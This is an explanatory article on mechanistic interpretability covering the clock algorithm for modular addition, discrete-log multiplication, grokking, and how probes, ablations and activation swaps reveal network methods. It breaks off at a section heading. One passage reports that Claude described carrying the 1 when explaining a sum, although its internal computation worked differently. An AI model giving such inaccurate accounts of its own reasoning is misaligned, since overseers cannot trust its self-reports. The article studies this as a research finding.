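# How trained neural networks solve problems in ways people do not, and the efficient solutions nobody designed

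## What it means for a trained network to have a method

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that uses billions of weights to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers choose the layout of the network, supply examples, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right ones, rather than setting the weights by hand.

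A trained network's method, or algorithm, is the sequence of internal steps it takes from input to output. A programmer who writes an addition routine has to spell out the steps, but people can train a network to add without knowing how it does so. The network computes every output by arithmetic, and someone has to work out afterwards what procedure that arithmetic carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this work, and in some cases they have found compact procedures that nobody intended or expected.

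### Training rewards outputs, whatever produced them

Training usually starts from random weights. For a language model the examples come from ordinary text. Given "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a formula called the loss turns the probability of the actual next word into a penalty. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, so "Francisco" at 10% costs 2.3 and "Francisco" at 90% costs 0.1. The training procedure then works out, for each weight w, how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

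new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Repeated over a huge body of text, these small steps drive the penalty down.

The penalty depends only on outputs. The calculation runs back through the internal layers, but an internal number counts only through its effect on the final error. If a table of memorised answers and a general rule give the same outputs on the training examples, they get the same penalty. We can therefore infer little from the training goal about how the network meets it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use this point against the common inference that a system trained only to predict the next word must only be matching word statistics.

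Networks can produce the same outputs from different internal values. A network with only two weights, one after the other, can multiply its input by 6 using weights of 2 and 3, or 12 and ½. Given the input 5, the first version passes a 10 between its layers and the second passes a 60, and both output 30. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for two-layer networks that only multiply and add. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights (matrices). Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the internal patterns but not the outputs, because Q cancels out. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that made its internal patterns draw an elephant when plotted. They then reshaped a network that recognises handwritten digits until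 its internal patterns resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer on any training image.

Braun and colleagues constructed these cases on purpose. Ordinary training does not produce elephants, and their analysis does not cover how training reaches a solution. They also found that random noise in the weights removes much of the freedom, because the networks with the smallest expected error under such noise are ones in which the training data determine how similar any two internal patterns are. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does good performance on unseen examples. One could also fairly object that the 2-and-3 network and the 12-and-½ network hardly differ in method, since both multiply twice. They differ in representation, the pattern of internal numbers by which a network encodes something.

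Networks can also differ by more than a change of scale. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points to one reason, which is that a task only requires a network to keep the information that determines the answer, so two networks can discard different parts of the rest. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that output the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a researcher can draw the activity of any unit as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from conventional training towards a fixed target. The evolved network came close to a modular breakdown of the picture, while the conventionally trained one had split single regularities into disconnected, redundant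 pieces. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, though their own evidence comes from toy image networks. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a network with the right answers must contain a tidy method.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, and so are many of the small networks whose inner workings researchers have analyzed. The text "36+59=" can illustrate a transformer's parts.

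The transformer receives the text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or symbols. An embedding step looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token and adds information about the token's position. From then on each token has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every later part of the network reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so that the vector at the end is a plain sum:

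final vector = embedding + what the attention layers added + what the MLP layers added

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the whole architecture this way. This view is convenient for analysis because a sum can be split back into its terms.

Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on. It scores each key against the query by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. It then converts the scores into shares that sum to one, multiplies each value vector by its share, and adds the results to the current token's stream. This is how the "=" token can hold information about both 36 and 59.

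The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one token's vector at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix brings the list back to the original length, and the layer adds the result to the stream. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of these layers could be replaced by a single matrix.

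After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the network's top prediction, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

A network's architecture narrows the search for its method before anyone examines the weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, in which only the logits at the last token counted. Information moves between tokens only during attention, so the network can combine two numbers only after attention has brought them to the same position.

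### One function, several algorithms

Two people can calculate 17 × 6 by different methods and get the same answer, so you can't tell from the answer alone which method each person used. One might split 17 into 10 and 7, work out 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, and add them to get 102. The other might double 17 to get 34, double 34 to get 68, and add 34 and 68 to get 102.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave this distinction its standard form in his book *Vision* (1982). He held that a full account of any information-processing device covers three levels. The first, computational theory, is what the device computes (here, multiplication) and why. The second, representation and algorithm, is how the device writes the numbers down and which steps it takes. The third, implementation, is the physical machinery, whether neurons, transistors or pencil and paper. Marr's own example was a supermarket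 cash register. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register, although the two share no physical parts.

Marr also stressed that the choice of algorithm depends heavily on the representation. Splitting 17 into 10 and 7 is easy in Arabic numerals because they display powers of ten. Doubling is easy in binary because it only appends a zero, turning 10001 (17) into 100010 (34). Similarly, storing numbers as points on a circle makes it easy for a network to compute sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock face. The clock algorithm uses this property.

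Earlier work that applied Marr's levels to machine learning often used "the algorithm" to mean the training procedure. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that researchers can now study the trained model itself at the algorithmic level, and questions about a network's method are about the algorithm in this sense. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the levels with sample claims about a language model. A claim about function is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. A claim about the algorithm is that the model first finds the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb. A claim about implementation is that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

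*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the border between the last two is blurry in neural networks. A weight matrix is both a step in the calculation and the thing that carries it out. As a rule of thumb, a description belongs to the algorithm if it could also be true of another network with quite different weights.

### "Different from how humans do it"

The phrase "in ways people do not" can mean that a network's method differs from the procedure people learn at school, from what people report doing, or from what neurons in the brain do. Writers often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

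A network's method is easiest to compare with the one taught in school, since the school procedure is public and only the network needs investigating. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one path that estimates the rough size of the sum alongside another that works out the last digit. Schools instead teach children to start with the units and carry the 1.

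Someone doing the sum in her head might say that she guessed "ninety-something" and then got the 5 from 6 + 9, which is close to what Anthropic found in Claude. Only studies of people can show how common such reports are, and a report can be wrong about what the person did. When Anthropic asked Claude how it reached 95, the model described carrying the 1, which doesn't match its internal computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such hints. These findings about Claude are not evidence of what people say about their own arithmetic.

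A claim about the brain needs evidence from brains, and recordings of neurons may not be enough. Marr urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from neurophysiology. He trusted behaviour more, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Perceptual experiments led him and Tomaso Poggio to give up their first proposal for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. To compare a network's activity with a brain's, researchers often measure how well the internal patterns of one predict those of the other, and take a high score as a sign of similar processing. But when Braun and colleagues tried this on simulated networks, the score depended mainly on how tightly the task constrained each network's representation, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

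Running several processes at once also does little to distinguish networks from people. Beckmann and Queloz count parallel mechanisms among the things that make language models strange, but they grant that people rely on shortcuts and competing processes too. They end up defending a narrower contrast, which is that people can override their shortcuts in favour of a single unifying principle.

### Reading, removing and replacing activations

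Claims about a network's method usually refer to features and circuits. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activations (the internal numbers it computes for an input) that represents one recognisable property of that input. Beckmann and Queloz describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. Features seldom match single neurons, because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly.

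A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out part of a computation. In the circuit called an induction head, an early attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a later head finds the mark and raises the logit for "Jordan". The same circuit works on random tokens, so it cannot rely on a stored fact about Michael Jordan.

Suppose a researcher suspects that some network multiplies 17 by 6 by splitting the 17, and wants to find the intermediate 42.

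A researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and tests whether some quantity can be read from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, checks whether w · x + b is positive, where x is the list of activations and w and b are learned numbers. The best-known use is on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello but never given the board or the rules. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Li and colleagues recovered the state of the board from its activations with nonlinear probes, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but failed with linear ones. Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with linear probes by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". So when a probe fails, it may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong quantity. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is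 present, not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may even compute the quantity itself, for example by getting 42 from the digits 7 and 6 when the network never multiplies them.

Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network to see what that part was needed for. If zeroing the part suspected of holding 42 changes the answer from 102 to 60, that supports the suspicion a good deal. Nanda and colleagues removed the suspected circuit from their modular addition network to see how well it did with memorised answers alone, then removed everything else to see how well the circuit worked by itself. But ablation does not reveal how a part does its job. An unchanged answer also does not prove that the part was idle, because a parallel path may have done the same work. A ruined answer may only mean that the removal put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

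Activation replacement swaps an internal value for a different one, often taken from another input. In 23 × 6, the units contribute 3 × 6 = 18. If a researcher copies that 18 over the 42 while the network works on 17 × 6, a network that splits 17 into 10 and 7 should output 60 + 18 = 78, which is wrong for both problems and which few other methods would produce. Experiments on real models use the same logic. When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and swapped the internal "Texas" concepts for "California" ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues flipped the colour of a disc in the network's internal representation of the board, and the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

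A successful swap is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the output depends on what the pattern stands for. But the swap may change more than the researcher intended, and an extreme replacement may reveal little about how the model normally works. For example, when researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. A successful swap also confirms only one step of a method, and only for the inputs tested, so interpreting the whole method requires further checks. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short, simple prompts its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, and that some of the mechanisms they reveal may be artefacts of the tools.

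## Adding numbers by rotating a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock face has a modulus of 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. To add 70 and 60 with a modulus of 113, most people would add them to get 130, then subtract 113 to get 17.

In 2022 a team at OpenAI trained a small transformer on sums of this kind with a modulus of 97. The team gave it example sums but no explanation of what a modulus is. When the researchers plotted the network's internal representation of the numbers in two dimensions, it formed a circle, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* Their paper did not explain how the network used the circle. Nanda and colleagues explained this in 2023 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the first complete reverse engineering of a network trained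 on this task. They named the method Fourier multiplication, and other researchers later called it the clock algorithm.

Their one-layer transformer has four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 neurons. It receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and gives its answer, a number from 0 to 112, at the "=". Each of the 113 numbers is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 is larger than 56 or that the two share a digit. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest. It memorised the training sums early but began to get the unseen sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

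### The steps of the clock algorithm

The embedding step puts each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order. At frequency 14 they go round 14 times, so each number sits 14/113 of a turn beyond the one before it. The network stores the position of a as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It doesn't have to calculate these cosines and sines, because training can store their values in the embedding table as easily as any others.

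The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points into a third, at the angle w(a + b). The formulas for this are the angle-addition identities of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result wraps round automatically. A sum of 130 lands on the same point as 17, because the extra 113 steps make k full turns. The network therefore does not need a separate step to check whether the sum is too large.

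Finally, the output layer compares this point with the position of every candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer, because the two points then coincide, and it is lower for every other c. For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so they can serve as output weights. Scoring a candidate then only takes a weighted sum of two numbers that the network has already computed. The network runs the whole procedure at several frequencies in parallel and adds up the scores, giving each frequency k its own weight α:

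logit of c ≈ sum over k of α × cos(w(a + b − c))

### An example with modulus 7

If the modulus is 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the ordinary sum is 9, and subtracting 7 leaves 2.

At frequency 1 each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of −0.975. The number 4 sits at 205.7°, with a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of −0.434. The identities give

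cosine of the sum = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222

sine of the sum = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

The point with these coordinates lies at about 103°, which is two steps round the circle, where the number 2 sits. The scores of the seven candidates depend on how many frequencies the network adds together:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
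|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores highest in every column, so a single frequency is enough. Adding frequencies increases the margin, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one, from 0.38 to 1.60 and then to 3.5. At frequency 1, the candidates 1 and 3 score well because they are next to 2 on the circle. At frequency 2, they are two-sevenths of a turn away from it and their scores are negative. The cosines all equal 1 only at the right answer, and elsewhere they partly cancel.

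Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would add nothing new, because they produce the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1. This pairing also explains the −0.5. For a wrong answer, the angles at frequencies 0 to 6 are spread evenly round the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The cosine at frequency 0 is 1, so the other six add up to −1. Those six form three equal pairs, so the cosines at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 add up to half of that, −0.5.

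With a modulus of 113, the neighbours are much closer. Any single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answers 0.9985. The small gap matters because the training penalty depends on the probability of the right answer, which depends on the gaps between logits. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable as the runner-up, a network using one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 18 when the modulus is 7, but by about 4,500 when it is 113. The training procedure also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero and so discourages such large multipliers.

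Nanda and colleagues illustrate the remedy with their network's frequencies. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full round. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. A candidate that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52. If the network's five frequencies counted equally, the right answer's scores would total 5, compared with about 2.6 for the candidate off by 16 and about 1.4 for the candidate off by 8.

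### How the layers multiply

The angle-addition identities require products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). A weight matrix can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add the results, so it cannot multiply one input by another. The network has to compute these products with its nonlinear parts.

Attention supplies some of them, because a head multiplies value vectors by shares of attention. In this network, the share that "=" gives to a is close to

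½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

where α and β are constants for each head. The value vector of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), so share times value yields products of a cosine or sine of b with a cosine or sine of a. Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical value vectors, so their variations cancel and together they just make the original sines and cosines larger.

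The MLP layer supplies the remaining products, which is harder to see, because its only nonlinear step is ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that simple formulas with the right products approximate most neurons well. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains where the products come from, using a network whose attention layer just averages the vectors of a and b. Adding two cosines already produces a kind of product:

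cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

As the sum a + b increases, the last factor is a wave with half the required speed. ReLU cuts off the wave's negative half, and the clipped wave contains the required cos(w(a + b)), at twice the original speed, along with unwanted components. Each neuron for a given frequency receives the wave with a different shift φ, and its output weight for candidate c follows cos(wc + 2φ). When the network adds up the neurons, the unwanted components largely cancel. With infinitely many evenly spaced shifts, the sum would become an integral equal to exactly ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)). A real layer approximates this integral with a limited number of neurons.

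The weakness of this version is that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) remains in the result. When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, that frequency contributes almost nothing, so the other frequencies have to determine the answer. Averaging two points instead of adding their angles is characteristic of a variant called the pizza algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the problem can be avoided. If each neuron gets one random shift for a and a separate one for b, the dependence on a − b averages out, and the probability that a ReLU network built this way gives the right answer approaches 1 as the layer grows wider. The proof uses weights set by hand, so it shows that ReLU neurons can carry out the algorithm, but not whether training will find it.

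### The evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues present four lines of evidence that their network uses the clock algorithm. The first is that waves appear throughout the network. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding table. With 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies, and an unstructured table would contain some of each. This one contained appreciable amounts of only six, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention patterns, neurons and logits were also periodic. Like a successful probe, this evidence does not show that the network uses the waves.

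The weights between the neurons and the logits provide a more specific test. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, these weights should consist of cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the five key frequencies, which makes ten patterns. These ten patterns reproduce the weights with an error of under 0.55% of their total size. What the MLP layer feeds into each pattern should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and those terms account for between 93% and 98% of the variance. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million in all, and the clock formula with five fitted coefficients explains 95% of their variance.

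The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using the sines and cosines of one key frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. The output weights of each of these neurons use the same frequency. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the logits only through waves of frequency 14.

The fourth line of evidence comes from replacing or removing parts of the computation. On the test pairs, the original network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that it typically gave the right answer a probability of more than 99.9999%. Some of the results were:

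| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the clock formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten output patterns from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so removing the key frequencies makes the network no better than chance. Removing everything else improves it, though the improvement is tiny in absolute terms and affects almost no answers. The improvement matters because it is evidence about the 5% of the variance that the formula leaves out. If the network relied on a second method in that 5%, replacing the logits with the formula should have raised the loss, but the loss fell to a fifth of its original value.

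The account is less complete at the level of neurons, since 79 of them do not fit the pattern well, and the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later layers barely use. But the account of the path from the MLP layer to the answer seems complete. The researchers repeated the main checks on four more networks that started from different random weights, and found the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, as one would expect. If a + b = c with modulus 113, then 14a + 14b = 14c as well, so the addition table gives no reason to favour one frequency over another.

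*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar structure in a diffusion model, a type of network that turns random noise into an image. Handwritten letters from A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and given two letters, the model had to draw the one for their sum. In the version with one fixed image per letter, the attention layer held separate waves for the two numbers, mainly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the next layer's nonlinear function, products of these waves had largely replaced them, with the signs and pairings that the angle-addition identities require. So the algorithm does not depend on number tokens or on an output layer that scores a list of candidates.

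### Why a circle and not a subtraction

A person who adds and then subtracts 113 only has to decide whether the total has reached 113. The answer rises with the total to 112 and then drops to 0, and a ReLU layer can handle this drop. If s is the total, ReLU(s − 112) − ReLU(s − 113) is 0 for whole numbers up to 112 and 1 from 113 on, so two neurons are enough to determine when to subtract.

The steps before and after the decision are more awkward. The network would first need to represent each number by its size, although the tokens arrive without sizes or an order. It would also have to turn the final remainder r into 113 logits, with the highest at c = r. A weighted sum can do this by giving each c the logit 2rc − c², but when the right answer is 112, its logit is 12,544 and the logit for 111 is 12,543, a very small margin for numbers that large. Precision also matters where the remainder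 drops from 112 to 0, because a small error in s around 113 can move the result most of the way across the range.

On the circle, the step from 112 to 0 is the same as the step from 56 to 57. A small error in the angle moves the point only slightly, and all the quantities stay between −1 and 1. Most of the computation is table lookups and weighted sums, which a network does anyway. Only the products need nonlinear parts. Nanda told Quanta Magazine that "if you're built out of linear algebra, it actually makes a lot of sense" to add this way.

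Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, made part of this argument exact by comparing ReLU networks with networks whose neurons compute a sine. They proved that two sine neurons can add any fixed number of terms with any modulus, whereas the number of ReLU neurons has to grow with the number of terms. Their lower bound on ReLU neurons is negative for sums of two numbers, the task that Nanda and colleagues studied, so it doesn't show that ReLU networks have any difficulty with that task. In their experiments, sine networks remained almost perfectly accurate on sums far longer than those they had trained on, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance.

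The network's method clearly differs from the addition procedure people learn in school. The difference from mental arithmetic is less clear, since someone working out what time it will be in four hours may well picture a clock face and move around it. But she would count steps along the rim, without multiplying sines and cosines or scoring all twelve hours as candidates. Quanta Magazine goes further, saying that human neurons "just don't think like that", but cites no evidence from brains.

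### Turning multiplication into rotation

A circle is a less obvious way to represent modular multiplication than modular addition. Earlier studies reported that networks trained on multiplication used all frequencies at once, instead of the few sharp peaks seen with addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the researchers had examined the numbers in the wrong order.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Since 100 is 10² and 1,000 is 10³, their product is 10 to the power of 2 + 3. Remainders have a counterpart called the discrete logarithm. With modulus 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat. The discrete logarithm of a number is its place in this sequence, counting from 0, so the logarithm of 5 is 5 and the logarithm of 4 is 4. To multiply 5 by 4, you add their logarithms to get 9, then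 subtract 6 because the sequence repeats every six places. The result is 3, and the number in place 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Multiplying by any of these six numbers therefore rotates a circle with six positions, if the numbers are arranged around it in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5.

Nguyen used the architecture and settings of Nanda and colleagues to train a transformer to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero. The powers of 3 again run through all 112 remaining numbers. With the numbers in their usual order, the frequencies in the embedding had almost equal strengths. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even distribution and approaches 1 when everything is concentrated in one place, was 0.07. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm, the coefficient rose to 0.58, and four frequencies stood out: 2, 8, 47 and 56. In this order, 496 of the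 512 neurons had more than 85% of their strength at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

The remaining steps are those of the clock algorithm, with logarithms in place of the numbers. Because there are only 112 numbers, the embedding table can store each one at the position its logarithm requires, so the network does not have to calculate logarithms. Discrete logarithms of very large numbers are so hard to compute that some encryption systems rely on the difficulty.

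Unlike the circle for addition, this one has 112 positions, and because 112 is not prime, some frequencies put several numbers on the same point. Frequency 56 has only two points and separates the numbers with even logarithms from those with odd ones. Of the four key frequencies, only 47 puts every number on a different point. At the other three, the right answer r and the number 113 − r always fall on the same point. If the four frequencies had equal weights, r would score 4 and 113 − r would score 2, and the difference would come entirely from frequency 47.

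Nguyen's evidence resembles two of the lines of evidence for addition, the waves in the embedding and the tuning of single neurons. The short, single-author workshop paper reports no ablations, so nobody has yet shown that the network fails without these four frequencies. In follow-up runs, Nguyen found between four and seven key frequencies for each of ten prime moduli from 59 to 113. With modulus 113, about 80% of the random starting points led to the same mechanism, and the paper does not describe what the other networks learned.

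## Why training finds such methods, and whether every network finds the same one

A network that has memorised its training sums already gets every one of them right, so those sums alone do not explain why it later switches to a circle. According to several explanations, the circle is more efficient. Researchers use "efficient" in at least three senses, and a network can be efficient in one sense but wasteful in another.

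### What "efficient" means

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two circuits both give the right answer a logit of 20, but the first has weights of size 10 and the second has weights of size 15, the first is more efficient.

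Efficiency can also mean using few frequencies. With a modulus of 113, 56 frequencies are available, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed made significant use of five.

Finally, a network can be efficient in the sense that it has the largest possible margin for weights of a given size. This is close to Varma and colleagues' definition, but it can conflict with using few frequencies. In the earlier example with modulus 7, adding frequencies raised the margin, and it still does if the network divides a fixed total strength equally among them. The margin is then 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with two and 1.17 with all three, so the network with the largest margin uses every frequency.

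### What happens before the late jump

In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, accuracy on unseen sums jumped late in training, but the clock algorithm had been developing long before that. They tracked its development by repeating their two ablations throughout training, one that kept only the key frequencies and one that removed them.

They divided training into three phases. During memorisation, the network gets the training sums right without relying on the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it does steadily better when restricted to the key frequencies and steadily worse when they are removed, while the ordinary training and test losses barely change. During cleanup, weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums rises sharply. The clock algorithm is therefore largely in place before this rise, but its effect is presumably hidden because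 the memorised part adds wrong logits on unseen sums.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured this hidden progress in another way. They trained 20 networks on addition with modulus 31 and examined a stretch of training chosen in advance. During that stretch, every network got all its training sums right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. At intervals, they also fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden activations, using only the training sums and without changing the network itself. The new layer reached 90% on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the hidden layer already contained the information needed to solve them. However, their training rule takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, which keeps the weights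 moving on a flat loss more than ordinary training would.

### Why memorised answers lose out

Varma and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explain the switch by weight decay. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = average penalty on the training sums + α/2 × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Once a network gets every training sum right, it can still lower the penalty by making its logits larger and so its answers more confident. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which the second term punishes. If the network contains both a memorising circuit and a general one, training can lower the total by strengthening whichever circuit gives more logit for its weights and shrinking the other.

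The general circuit is more efficient when there are enough training examples. A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general circuit already gets the new examples right and does not have to change. With only a handful of examples, memorising is more efficient, and at some critical size of the training set the two are equally efficient.

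Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorizing one, because otherwise there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one right on all inputs and the other right only on the training inputs. Training could adjust only how strongly each table counted. When the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

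The best evidence for this account is that it predicted two effects nobody had reported. The first is that a network that has already grokked will go back to memorising if training continues on a set smaller than the critical size. The researchers observed this and called it ungrokking. It is strange because the smaller set contains nothing that contradicts what the network has learned. They also predicted, and found, that some networks trained on sets near the critical size improve late but only partly, in one case to 83% accuracy on unseen examples.

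An experiment in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* fits the same account. The researchers gave a tenth of the training sums random answers, which a network can only memorise. Without weight decay, the network learned both the correct and the random answers but got no unseen sums right. With a little weight decay, it got nearly everything right, including the random answers. With five times as much, it still generalised well but forgot the random answers, and with ten times as much, it failed to learn.

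Efficiency in this sense explains why a general method can replace a memorised table, but not why that method uses waves, since any other general circuit with small enough weights could also replace the table.

### Why the general method uses waves

According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's summary, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about networks with one wide hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs, trained on the complete addition table. If such a network has the largest possible margin for weights of a given size, each neuron uses a single frequency, and together the neurons use every frequency. These networks must therefore use waves to reach the largest margin.

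The theorem measures the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's list of weights and adding up the cubes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squares. A squaring neuron's contribution also grows with the cube of its weights, because it depends on the input weights twice and the output weights once. With the theorem's measure, a given contribution therefore carries the same penalty whether one large neuron makes it or many small ones do, but with ordinary weight decay the penalty is smaller for one large neuron. The result may therefore not hold for ordinary training. The theorem also describes the best network without showing that training reaches it.

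*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of that link. When all the weights are still tiny, every logit is close to zero, and lowering the usual loss is nearly the same as raising the gap between the right answer's logit and the average logit. This is a looser margin than the gap to the highest wrong logit, but training still starts out in a direction roughly consistent with the margin argument.

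Waves also appear for a more direct reason. Adding 5 moves every number five places round the cycle, and shifting a wave by five places gives a wave of the same frequency with a different starting point. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* uses this fact to derive the waves from the training data. In a network with small initial weights, the main terms in the weight updates depend on how often each pair of inputs occurs with each answer. For modular addition, these statistics amount to a set of shifts, so the updates split into separate sets of equations, one for each frequency. Unlike the analysis by He and colleagues, this derivation does not need to assume in advance that waves have anything to do with addition.

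### How random starting weights pick the frequencies

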